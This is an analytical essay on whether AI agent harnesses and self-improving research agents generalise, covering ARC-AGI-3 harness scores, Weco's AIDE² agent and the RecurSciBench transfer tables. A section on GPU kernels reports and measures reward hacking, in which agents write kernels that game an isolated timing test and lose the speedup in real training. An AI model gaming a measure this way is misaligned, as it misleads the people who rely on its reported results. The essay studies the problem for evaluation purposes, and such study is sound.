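ARC Prize distinguishes task-specific from domain-specific overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone who knows the public games builds an agent and then tests it on those same games. ARC Prize released an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, such as by training it on similar games or writing strategies for such games into its harness. This preparation also helps on new ARC-AGI-3 games, so testing on new games can reveal only task-specific overfitting.

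ARC Prize tries to exclude both kinds from its official leaderboard. Under its April 2026 rules, it tested every model on the semi-private games with the same short prompt and no added tools. It lists harnesses separately on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores on the public games.

### The pre-launch test

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, outside researchers built harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. ARC Prize ran them on the full public set, which the researchers could not yet access. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model use Python to search the record of its past actions. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a harness's performance on seen games "does not translate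 to unseen environments, much less to novel domains".

But TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers worked with, so by ARC Prize's account the 97.1% was a success on an unseen game. The game was not especially easy, either. Only 6 of 12 people solved it, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, while all ten who tried r11l solved that one. A small doubt remains because the preview also included three hidden games, which ARC Prize promised on its *ARC-AGI-3* preview page to release in August 2025. If TR87 was one of them, the Duke team could have seen it. Otherwise, the two results show that the harness transferred well to one new game and not to another. Neither result is evidence of how it would do in novel domains, since every game in the test came from ARC-AGI-3.

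The average over all the games also suggests that a good deal carried over. The Duke harness has a score of 50.2% on the community leaderboard, in an entry dated 13 March 2026, about two weeks before the launch. Even if it scored 100% on each of the three games the team knew, its average on the other 22 must have been at least

(25 × 50.2 − 3 × 100) / 22 ≈ 43.4%

The entry does not name the backbone model, and nobody outside the team has verified the score.

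A second harness from the preview period, built by the company Symbolica, had a similar result. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08% with Opus 4.6. The harness had solved all three preview games, yet at launch it scored only 7.13% on one of them, ls20. Even with perfect scores on the other two, its average on the 22 new games would be about 32%. The launch version of ls20 may differ from the preview version, and this was a single run, but knowing a game beforehand did not guarantee a high score on it.

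François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, made a different objection in lairv's forum thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*. He called Symbolica's harness entirely specific to ARC-AGI-3, citing its prompts. This is a charge of domain-specific overfitting, which good scores on unseen ARC-AGI-3 games cannot rule out. Regardless of the pre-launch test, ARC Prize also excludes harnesses because it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who designed the harness.

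### What a score of 0% can hide

The BP35 result is an example of a floor effect, in which a test is too hard to distinguish between weak performances. An agent earns nothing in ARC-AGI-3 until it completes a level. The official rules stop it after five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%. Completing only the first level this slowly would give a game score of 0.1% to 0.2%, depending on how many levels the game has. If the pre-launch test used the same limit, 0.0% means that Opus 4.6 did not complete the first level.

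The harness may still have helped, because the score doesn't count progress on an unfinished level. With the harness, the model might have worked out half of the rules or come within a few moves of finishing the level, and the score would be the same. The scores without a harness also omit this progress. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on both games without one, but was evidently much closer to solving TR87.

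The two scores of zero also don't show that the harness was too narrow for BP35. The game may have been too hard for Opus 4.6 with any harness, in which case there was no gain to transfer. Symbolica's harness scored only 0.22% on BP35 with the same model. A tester could separate the two explanations by trying a harness tuned on BP35 itself, or the original harness with a stronger model.

The Duke team later did something close to the second experiment. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, developed their design further and ran it with the newer model Claude Fable 5, allowing 2,000 actions per game. Taking the better of two runs on most games, they reached an average of 97.4% on the public set. BP35 must have contributed at least 35%, because the other 24 games could not have produced that average alone:

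25 × 97.4 − 24 × 100 = 35

By then the team could study BP35, so this was no longer a test on an unseen game. But the result suggests that the earlier score of zero more likely came from a limit of the model or the action budget than from a design that suits only certain games.

### The Duke design on NetHack

PRO-LONG writes every action and every resulting board to a text file, which the agent searches with code. Fox and colleagues compared it with the same coding agent without the file. This is a much fairer baseline than a model with no tools, since both agents could run Python and keep their own notes. Both prompts also contained the same advice about ARC-AGI-3, such as that most games have a step budget, so the advice cannot explain the difference in the agents' results.

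The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show everything the player needs to know. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks at once through a maze, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, where the board largely shows how the puzzle works, both agents did well. Transfer between games may be so uneven because searching the log helps only when a game depends on information from earlier turns.

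Fox and colleagues also tested the design outside ARC-AGI-3, on the dungeon game NetHack. A game can take more than 10,000 actions and ends for good when the character dies. The score estimates the probability that a human player who had got that far would win. Each agent played the same dungeon five times in a row and could carry its log or notes from one attempt to the next. The NetHack figures below are averages of the best score in five attempts.

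| Test | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 public games, GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 41.2% |
| NetHack, GPT-5.6 | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| NetHack, Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 11.3% |

The NetHack scores roughly doubled. Most of the gain came from learning across attempts, and on the first attempt the log gave only a modest advantage. Fox and colleagues gave both agents the same tips on hunger and prayer, so the comparison is fair. But the tips were part of new prompts they wrote for NetHack, so the comparison tests whether the idea of a searchable log carries over, not whether the finished ARC-AGI-3 harness does. NetHack is also another turn-based game on a grid, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

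### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It resembles the original setup, which ARC Prize had described as using no harness, except that the original prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations (compaction) so that the model can continue.

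ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
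| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 to 81 points. Extra compute cannot explain the gain, because the Provider Adapter runs cost 34% to 60% less. On the games both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens.

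Whether this large gain reflects overfitting depends on whether the change would help on other tasks, not on the gain's size. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning requires no knowledge of coloured grids, levels or resets, and should help with any long job in which later steps depend on earlier conclusions. The Standard harness may have prevented Astra from using much of what it had already worked out. This fits the odd result at the bottom of the table, where Astra did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. Without hidden reasoning, it may have written more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the Standard harness does keep.

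Whether the Provider Adapter is general remains to be tested. A tester could run Astra on other tasks, such as long software projects or research, with each harness and see whether the gain recurs. If it appeared only on ARC-AGI-3, the tester would have reason to suspect that the features suit these games in particular.

Neither score can rule out domain-specific overfitting inside the model. ARC Prize suspects that laboratories' training data covered its earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. If OpenAI had trained Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the scores with both harnesses would be higher. If that training had also used the same context features, the gap between the scores could be larger than on unfamiliar work. There is no direct evidence of such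 training, but comparing harnesses on one benchmark could not detect it.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result on its leaderboard, labeled Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's features would get.

### Harnesses made for other work

Another test of generality is to run a harness built for other work on these games. In May 2026 ARC Prize adapted one, OpenClaw, and gave it memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% on the public games. The leaderboard does not list the model used, so a weak model may explain the low score. Still, the result shows that memory and code execution alone are not enough for a high score.

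*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for coding and other long tasks. It gives the model a Python session that stays open, lets it start other agents, and stores notes and procedures for later use. According to the paper's summary, the harness raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%.

It is hard to tell how much of this 65-point rise is due to the harness, because the 30% is not the score of the same model in a plain harness on the same games. Karten and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex with matched prompts and settings, but these runs scored below the results that Anthropic and OpenAI had published, so they used the published results. They acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness. Their own runs would have been a better baseline, even though the gain would then have looked larger.

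Prime Agent also drew on earlier work with these games, so they were not entirely new to it. Its instructions for ARC-AGI-3 are adapted from PRO-LONG's, and it includes an earlier system, Continual Harness, which was tested on Pokémon games before ARC-AGI-3 (Karten, *Continual Harness*). That system scored 20.5% on the public set in June, so the 95.5% must have come from the later additions, the new prompt or a different model.

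Karten and colleagues made better-matched comparisons on other kinds of task. They ran three models on nine long tasks, including searching large texts and writing emulators (programs that imitate another computer). Each model ran once in Prime Agent and once in another harness.

| Backbone model | Other harness | Tasks on which Prime Agent scored higher | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Pi-mono | 8 of 9 | +3.8 points |
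| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 6 of 9 | +0.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 6 of 9 | +1.0 points |

With the two stronger models, the differences are mostly too small to mean much, especially as Karten and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty. They also found that the choice of harness made little difference to the records agents set in speeding up the training of a small language model. Prime Agent's gains on these tasks can't be compared with its 65-point gain on ARC-AGI-3, so they don't show that its skill failed to transfer. The baselines on these tasks were complete harnesses, whereas the 30% baseline on ARC-AGI-3 was a published score from another setup.

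*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 running in Strands, an open-source kit for building agents. The developers describe the harness as the same minimal one that their users run every day. The general agent loop may well be the same, but the published code shows that the layer around it follows Duke's PRO-LONG, whose research the developers credit. That layer writes the boards to a log, loads a set of tools named after PRO-LONG, and clears the action file before each call because PRO-LONG does. The result is good evidence that PRO-LONG's design works in somebody else's software, but it does not show how an unadapted production harness would perform.

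Strands Agents compare their 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but the two scores come from different harnesses and different games. The official score is from the semi-private set, which is harder. The table separates the two sets.

| System | Games | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
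| Claude Opus 5, official score | Semi-private | 30.16% | ARC Prize |
| Strands with Claude Opus 5 | Public | 99.95% | Its developers |
| Prime Agent | Public | 95.5% | Its developers |
| Duke harness, March 2026 | Public | 50.2% | Its developers |
| OpenClaw | Public | 5.2% | ARC Prize |

To find the effect of Strands itself, one would run Opus 5 on the same public games with the same tools but no log, as Fox and colleagues did with their models.

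### Results on the public and hidden games since the launch

Scores on the public games are also now too close to the maximum to measure further improvement. In *Memento 3* (October 2026), a coding agent completes all 25 games with a score of 100%, using 7,518 actions compared with a human baseline of 17,135. Reported scores for several other systems are 99% or more. The games have been public since March, so any amount of task-specific fitting may have contributed to these scores.

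Hidden games are a better test, but ARC Prize releases only average scores for them, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, so outsiders cannot check whether a harness does well on most private games or very well on a few. In the 2026 competition, which uses hidden games, the leading entry at the end of June was The Duck, by the company Tufa Labs. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), it runs a small open model that writes and executes Python, much like the Duke harness. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model worse. The developer of the third-placed entry said that checks on the public games had poorly predicted the competition score.

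The Duck's first-place finish is evidence that the Duke approach works on games its builders have never seen. It doesn't show how much the approach contributes, because the second- and third-place entries used a different model and also chose their actions without writing code.

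## A self-improved research agent on outside benchmarks: AIDE²

Several of the highest harness scores on ARC-AGI-3 have no matching starting version to compare against. AIDE², a system built by Weco AI, allows a cleaner comparison. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another for eight days. They then ran the starting agent and two of its descendants on four benchmarks not used in the rewriting.

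### The two loops

The inner agent does research in a narrow sense. It receives working code and a score to raise, edits the code until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, and returns one version. Its tasks come from three families. In machine-learning engineering, it trains models to do well on a given measure. In heuristic algorithm engineering, it looks for good solutions to combinatorial problems like those in programming contests. In harness engineering, it improves the prompts and code of other agents.

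Each task has a public score, which the inner agent sees while it works, and a private score on data it never sees. The inner agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if its grade is higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, also keeps building on weaker agents.

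The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years. It also served as the human-built agent for comparison.

The run produced 100 candidates, including the starting agent. The loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The outside tests cover only agents from the eight-day run, which may not be typical because it had the most accepted rewrites.

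Most of the changes look general. The starting agent always works on its highest-scoring solution and puts the full history of its attempts into each prompt. The step-85 agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as conservative edits and aggressive rewrites, favouring those that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also continues its best solution under a different strategy. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a run, they were about a seventh as long as the starting agent's on one benchmark and about a fiftieth as long on two others. Shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

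One change in the step-85 agent applies to only one tuning task. That task's private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch could raise the grade without making the agent better at research, so part of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may be specific to that task.

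### First-order and second-order generalisation

Srikanth and colleagues distinguish two ways an improvement can generalise. In first-order generalisation, it carries over from the public score to the private score on the same tasks. In second-order generalisation, it carries over from the tasks used to choose the agent to benchmarks that had no influence on the choice.

The private grade was a useful filter. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so the loop might have accepted them if it had used public scores.

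But the private grade is hidden only from the inner agent. The outer loop uses it to pick the winner, so the selection effect inflates it. The seven accepted rewrites added 0.011 each on average, while the paper describes differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise. The human-built agent did not go through this selection, so comparing it with the final agent on the private grade is slightly unfair, a problem that only the second-order test avoids.

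### Scores on the outside benchmarks

ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions. In FML-Bench, agents try to improve real research code on topics such as privacy and causality. In WeatherBench 2, the agent tries to improve the part of a weather model that calculates how the atmosphere moves, and the score is the gain in forecast skill over the unmodified model.

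In the table, a seed is one independent repetition of a task, and each ± figure is one standard error.

| Benchmark and measure | Tasks × seeds | Starting agent | Step-47 agent | Step-85 agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 10 × 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile (0 to 1) | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
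| FML-Bench, improvement | 18 × 3 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The step-85 agent clearly improved on the starting agent on the first three benchmarks. It led by more than seven standard errors of the difference on ALE-Bench, and by about 3.5 on both MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. These standard errors probably measure only variation between seeds, as they do in another FML-Bench comparison, according to the paper. If so, they do not account for the chance that a different set of problems would have favoured a different agent.

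Extra spending can't explain these gains as easily as it could for Meta Agent Search. Every agent had the same spending limit per run, which was $5 on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench and $15 on WeatherBench 2. FML-Bench allowed each agent 100 steps, so shorter prompts could not give the step-85 agent extra attempts there, but they did prevent crashes. Five of the starting agent's 54 FML-Bench runs ended early because the prompt no longer fit in the model's context window, and these crashes may account for some of the gap.

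The paper also claims that the step-85 agent matches or exceeds the human-built one on all four benchmarks. That is fair, but only the lead on ALE-Bench is secure, and the human-built agent was a weak baseline there, scoring slightly below the starting agent. On MLE-Bench the step-85 agent leads by about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two are level.

Nobody tuned an agent on any of the four benchmarks themselves, so the share of gain kept is unknown.

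In a further experiment with a budget of $20 per run, Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting and step-85 agents with two stronger backbone models. On ALE-Bench, the step-85 agent did better than the starting agent with both models. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, and with Claude Fable 5, the stronger of the two models, the agents' scores were within one standard error of each other.

### How different the outside tasks are

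Three of the four benchmarks belong to task families that the loop used for tuning. ALE-Bench is heuristic algorithm engineering, and MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are machine-learning work. Srikanth and colleagues themselves call these three benchmarks in-distribution at the level of the task family. None of their tasks overlap with the tuning tasks, so the gains are good evidence that the agent did not memorise solutions or learn habits that suit only Weco's own tasks. However, the gains cannot show whether the agent improved at a different kind of work.

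The evidence for that comes from one task, WeatherBench 2, with three seeds per agent. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the weather model's numerical methods in all three runs, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each reached a comparable solution in at most one. A run's score therefore depends largely on whether the agent finds one particular idea, and the average scores don't show this.

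The step-85 agent succeeded in all three of its runs and the starting agent in one of three, which is a small difference. If both agents were equally likely to find the idea, and four of the six runs succeeded, the step-85 agent would have three of those successes one time in five. The step-47 agent's three successes make luck less likely, but the step-85 agent descends from it, so they are not evidence about an unrelated design. More runs would still test only one weather model. The paper's suggestion that the improvement extends to unfamiliar scientific computing would need support from several such problems.

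The weather task is also like the tuning tasks in that the agent gets working code and a score to raise, which much research doesn't offer. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, other agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, partly because the agents had dropped promising directions after testing them on poor or synthetic data. It isn't clear that a better way of searching for high scores would have helped.

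### The earlier checkpoint

The step-85 agent has a higher grade than the step-47 agent but scored slightly lower on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. This is consistent with late overfitting, in which the grade on the tuning tasks keeps rising while performance elsewhere declines.

Noise alone could explain both drops, though. The drop on MLE-Bench is 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.012. On WeatherBench 2 the drop is 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.006, and both agents had found essentially the same solution. The largest change between the two checkpoints is a gain of 77 points on ALE-Bench, or 2.8 standard errors.

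The later rewrites may also have made the agent more specialised. The grade is an average over three families, so the loop will accept a rewrite that helps a lot with heuristic algorithms but slightly harms machine-learning work. Srikanth and colleagues expect some unevenness for this reason. They would need about 18 times as many runs to reliably detect a true drop of 0.008 on MLE-Bench. Testing all seven accepted versions to see whether the MLE-Bench score declines steadily after step 47 would be more practical.

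### The private-split reminder

One of the discovered changes adds a sentence to every prompt that asks for code. It is a reminder that the score will depend on a private split of the data, which the model cannot see, and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. All the tuning tasks and some of the outside benchmarks are scored on a private split.

| Outside benchmark | What the paper reports about scoring | Does the reminder fit? |
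|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Private contest performance | Yes |
| MLE-Bench | Private percentile | Yes |
| FML-Bench | Improvement on a test measure | Probably |
| WeatherBench 2 | Forecast skill, which the agent optimises; no private split mentioned | Apparently not |

The reminder is legitimate advice and should help whenever a hidden test decides the outcome. But it is knowledge about how benchmarks work, and anyone could easily add it to any agent. If it produced much of the gain on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench, the new search strategy and the shorter prompts would deserve less credit. The gain on WeatherBench 2 is harder to explain this way. A later section covers the CHASE experiments, which deal with conventions that tasks share.

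The paper does not separate the effects of the individual changes, and it says that some parts of the final agent may do nothing. One rule, meant to avoid picking a solution with a lucky score, never changed which solution the agent picked. A simple check would be to add the reminder to the starting agent and rerun the benchmarks.

### Reward hacking on GPU kernels

Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on writing GPU kernels, a family of tasks that the loop had not used. GPU kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agents tried to speed up kernels from the KernelBench benchmark, and the only feedback they received was how fast each kernel ran when timed alone. Weco then put the kernels into the training code of three neural networks to see how much of the speedup remained.

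Weco scored 38 pairs, each consisting of a kernel and a network. It averaged the speedups over three seeds, then counted a pair as reward hacking if the kernel's speedup was above 1.02 when timed alone and the kernel then either kept less than half of that speedup in training or crashed. Under this definition, a kernel that merely overfits the timing test also counts, even if there was no attempt to cheat.

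| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Step-47 agent | 39% | 15 |
| Step-85 agent | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 pairs to 12 is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is 11 points, and the 95% interval for the 24-point fall runs from about 2 to 45 points. A sign test on the individual pairs would be significant at the 5% level if the step-85 agent hacked on at most four pairs where the starting agent had not. The step-85 agent hacked on only three fewer pairs than the human-built agent, which could easily be chance.

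Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's blog post about Weco's first announcement in July, reports rates of 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the step-85 agent and 42% for the human-built one. These fit 24, 13 and 16 of 38 pairs. The direction is the same as in the September paper, but each count differs by one to three pairs, which gives some idea of how stable the counts are.

The reward-hacking rate could also fall because an agent finds fewer speedups, since a kernel that is no faster than the original when timed alone can't count as reward hacking. The paper does not report how many kernels each agent really made faster, so readers can't rule this out.

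The length of the run also matters. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper on the same problem, found that the rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. Weco's agents had 20 steps, so it is unclear whether the step-85 agent would keep its advantage in longer runs or is only slower to start exploiting the timing test.

The private-split reminder is an obvious possible cause. Like the tuning tasks, the kernel test has a visible score that differs from the one that counts. Reminding the model that a hidden test will decide its score could lead it to write kernels that also work outside the visible test.

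### The improved agent as the outer agent

As in the hyperagent experiments, Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. They ran the outer loop with the step-47 agent and, for comparison, with the human-built agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent.

The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent got near its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40, but the runs varied too much to establish an advantage. Improvement on the inner tasks did not measurably carry over to the outer task.

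### Weco's role and independent checks

Weco designed the system, built the agent that represents human work, chose the outside benchmarks and ran all four agents on them. AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* names Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu as Weco's co-founders, and both co-wrote the paper. The company's platform does the same kind of work as the agents in the study, so good results help its business. However, Weco reported the inconclusive outer-loop test, and it used the final agent for its headline comparison on every benchmark, even where the earlier one had scored higher.

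No outside team appears to have repeated the tests. *Harness-S* (2026), a paper on training agents with several harnesses, mentions AIDE² as related work but does not check its results.

A full repeat of the eight-day search would be expensive, but rerunning the finished agents would not. At Weco's own spending limits, the ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 runs cost at most $875 per agent:

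10 × 10 × $5 + 22 × 3 × $5 + 3 × $15 = $875

An outside team with access to the agents' code could therefore test the starting and step-85 agents on all three for less than $2,000. Running 20 more seeds of the weather task would add $300 per agent and show whether the starting agent really finds the key idea so much less often.

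## Tuning on each field and testing on all: transfer tables from 2026

Weco tuned AIDE² on three kinds of task at once, so its results cannot show what the agent learned from each kind. A source-by-target table can show this. The tester tunes a separate copy of the system on each field, then runs every copy, unchanged, on every field. Each row gives the results of tuning on one field, and each column gives the results on one test field. The diagonal holds the same-field results, such as those of the physics-tuned copy on new physics tasks.

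Tuning once on each of four fields and testing each tuned system on all four gives 16 results from four tuning runs. The diagonal of the table holds the gains from tuning on the tested field itself, which are the denominators for the share of gain kept.

A weak row means one copy gained little on any field, even the one it was tuned on. Its source tasks may have been poor training material, or its tuning run may have gone badly by chance. A weak column means no copy gained much on that field, including the one tuned on it. The test tasks may be too hard or too easy for any tuning to help, as MMLU and GPQA perhaps were for Meta Agent Search, so a weak column is not evidence of overfitting.

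A weak diagonal means that tuning on a field improves results in that field no more than tuning on another field does. If all the cells show solid gains, the copies probably learned something general. If the gains are small and mixed, the copies may have learned nothing the test can detect.

### RecurSciBench

In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built such tables for four self-improving agents. A pipeline of language-model agents turned raw scientific datasets into tasks, using 38 sources for tuning and 20 for testing. The test has five tasks each from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and the Earth and space sciences. In a typical task, the agent builds a model to predict withheld measurements.

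All four agents use GLM-5.3-Flash as their backbone model. EvoScientist accumulates notes and written skills, InternAgent-1.5 keeps records of its experiments, and SIA-H rewrites its harness. HyperAgents, from Zhang and colleagues, can also rewrite its own procedure for finding improvements.

A task's score depends on the agent's error *e* and the error *r* of a reference solution:

score = *r* / (*r* + *e*)

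Matching the reference earns 0.5 and a perfect answer earns 1. The four starting versions averaged between 0.49 and 0.52. The table gives the average percentage change in score after tuning, with same-field results in bold.

| Agent | Tuned on | Physics | Life | Earth | Chemistry | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | Physics | **+4.30** | −2.22 | −1.65 | +1.13 | +0.39 |
| | Life | +2.20 | **−2.19** | +3.89 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
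| | Earth | +6.43 | −1.52 | **+1.47** | −3.37 | +0.75 |
| | Chemistry | +7.28 | −1.26 | +2.73 | **+0.21** | +2.24 |
| SIA-H | Physics | **+4.26** | +0.24 | −2.49 | −3.73 | −0.46 |
| | Life | −1.33 | **−0.50** | −2.08 | +1.17 | −0.68 |
| | Earth | +0.03 | +1.53 | **−2.85** | −1.78 | −0.77 |
| | Chemistry | +2.76 | −2.51 | +1.22 | **−8.07** | −1.65 |
| HyperAgents | Physics | **+5.09** | −3.69 | +1.90 | +3.43 | +1.68 |
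| | Life | −8.73 | **−1.80** | +4.21 | −3.60 | −2.48 |
| | Earth | −0.86 | −0.31 | **+1.18** | −1.21 | −0.30 |
| | Chemistry | −2.69 | −1.13 | −1.94 | **−0.66** | −1.61 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | Physics | **+6.61** | +0.56 | −1.52 | −1.04 | +1.15 |
| | Life | +9.49 | **−0.37** | −0.99 | +2.35 | +2.62 |
| | Earth | +3.71 | +1.20 | **+1.21** | −7.62 | −0.37 |
| | Chemistry | +5.39 | +2.10 | −4.60 | **+1.82** | +1.18 |

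EvoScientist improves overall whichever field it is tuned on, while SIA-H gets worse overall. HyperAgents gains 5.09% on physics after tuning on physics, but loses 0.86% to 8.73% on physics after tuning on any other field.

The same-field cells on the diagonal, however, average only +0.6% over all four agents, compared with +0.1% for the other cells. The copy tuned on the field being tested scored highest in only 3 of the 16 columns (four per agent), while picking a copy at random would find the best one in 4 columns on average. The experiment therefore gives no sign that practice in a field prepares an agent for that field better than practice elsewhere does.

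### Chance findings in a table of small cells

Each cell rests on five tasks, with at most three runs of each version per task. According to the standard errors that Xu and colleagues publish, 5 of the 64 cells differ from the starting version by more than 1.96 standard errors. If tuning had changed nothing, about 3 would do so by chance. The probability of at least one such false alarm among 64 independent cells is

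1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

and even for one agent's 16 cells it is 0.56.

Neither of the two most striking HyperAgents results on physics passes this threshold. The 5.09% gain is 1.8 standard errors from the starting score, and the 8.73% loss is 1.9. The two copies differ by 3.2 standard errors, which is stronger evidence, but the table contains 96 pairs that could be compared this way.

The cells are not independent, either, because all four in a column share the same starting score. InternAgent-1.5 gained on physics from every source, by 3.71% to 9.49%. But its starting score on physics has a standard error equal to about 5% of the score, so a few unlucky starting runs could have inflated all four gains. The same problem affects the overall results. Averaged over its four copies, EvoScientist scored 0.8 standard errors above its starting version, and SIA-H scored 0.8 below. When all four copies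 of a system gain or all four lose, much of the agreement may come from comparing them all with the same noisy starting score.

The remedy that needs the fewest extra runs is to test the starting version more often. With four tuned copies and a fixed total number of runs, comparisons are most precise when the starting version gets about twice as many runs as each copy. The tester can also choose which cells to examine before seeing any scores, or require a larger difference. For 64 cells, a threshold of about 3.4 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%. Only one cell passes that threshold. After tuning on physics, HyperAgents scored 3.69% lower on the life sciences, a fall of 5.2 standard errors.

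These standard errors cover only the noise in the test runs. Xu and colleagues tuned each agent once per field, and a second tuning run might have produced a different row of scores. HyperAgents had only four rewrites per field, compared with 50 to 200 rounds in the original experiments, so this was a weak test of that method.

### Rules that help or harm away from home

The paper's case studies show what the agents learned in one field and used in another. On chemistry tasks about curves, EvoScientist wrote a skill for making its validation data resemble the scored test. Two of the physics tasks require predictions beyond the observed range, one for the light emitted by a series of doped glasses and the other for the later part of a force test on laminates. In five of the six runs on these tasks, the chemistry-tuned copy held back the far end of its data and checked whether its model could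 predict it. All three of its laminate runs scored between 0.691 and 0.751, higher than every run of the starting version.

This seems to explain how tuning on chemistry could add 7.28% on physics but only 0.21% on chemistry. The rule helps only when the test requires extrapolation, and otherwise changes little. A system can therefore learn a real skill from tuning on one field that improves its score only on another, because the first field's test doesn't require that skill. The physics gain could also be luck, since it is only 2.2 standard errors above zero. The record of what the agent did makes luck less likely, although the researchers presumably chose the example after seeing the scores.

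HyperAgents also learned rules that caused similar harm. After tuning on physics, it kept the rule that simple, smooth models beat complex ones on small scientific datasets. On a life-science task, estimating leaf chlorophyll from images, all three runs mixed a simple linear model into their predictions and scored below every starting run. This is one of the tasks that contributed to the 3.69% fall.

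In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues tuned HyperAgents on all four fields together. It learned to submit the simplest model whenever several were nearly tied in validation. This rule was meant to prevent overfitting, and it was sensible on the source tasks, where validation had overstated the accuracy of the chosen models. But the rule was itself overfitted to those tasks. One test task is to predict the carbon dioxide flux in 2018 from that year's weather and three earlier years of data. Three years are too few for validation to separate the models clearly, so the rule applied. Two of the three runs submitted the historical average for each month and time of day, which ignores the weather. All three runs scored below every starting run.

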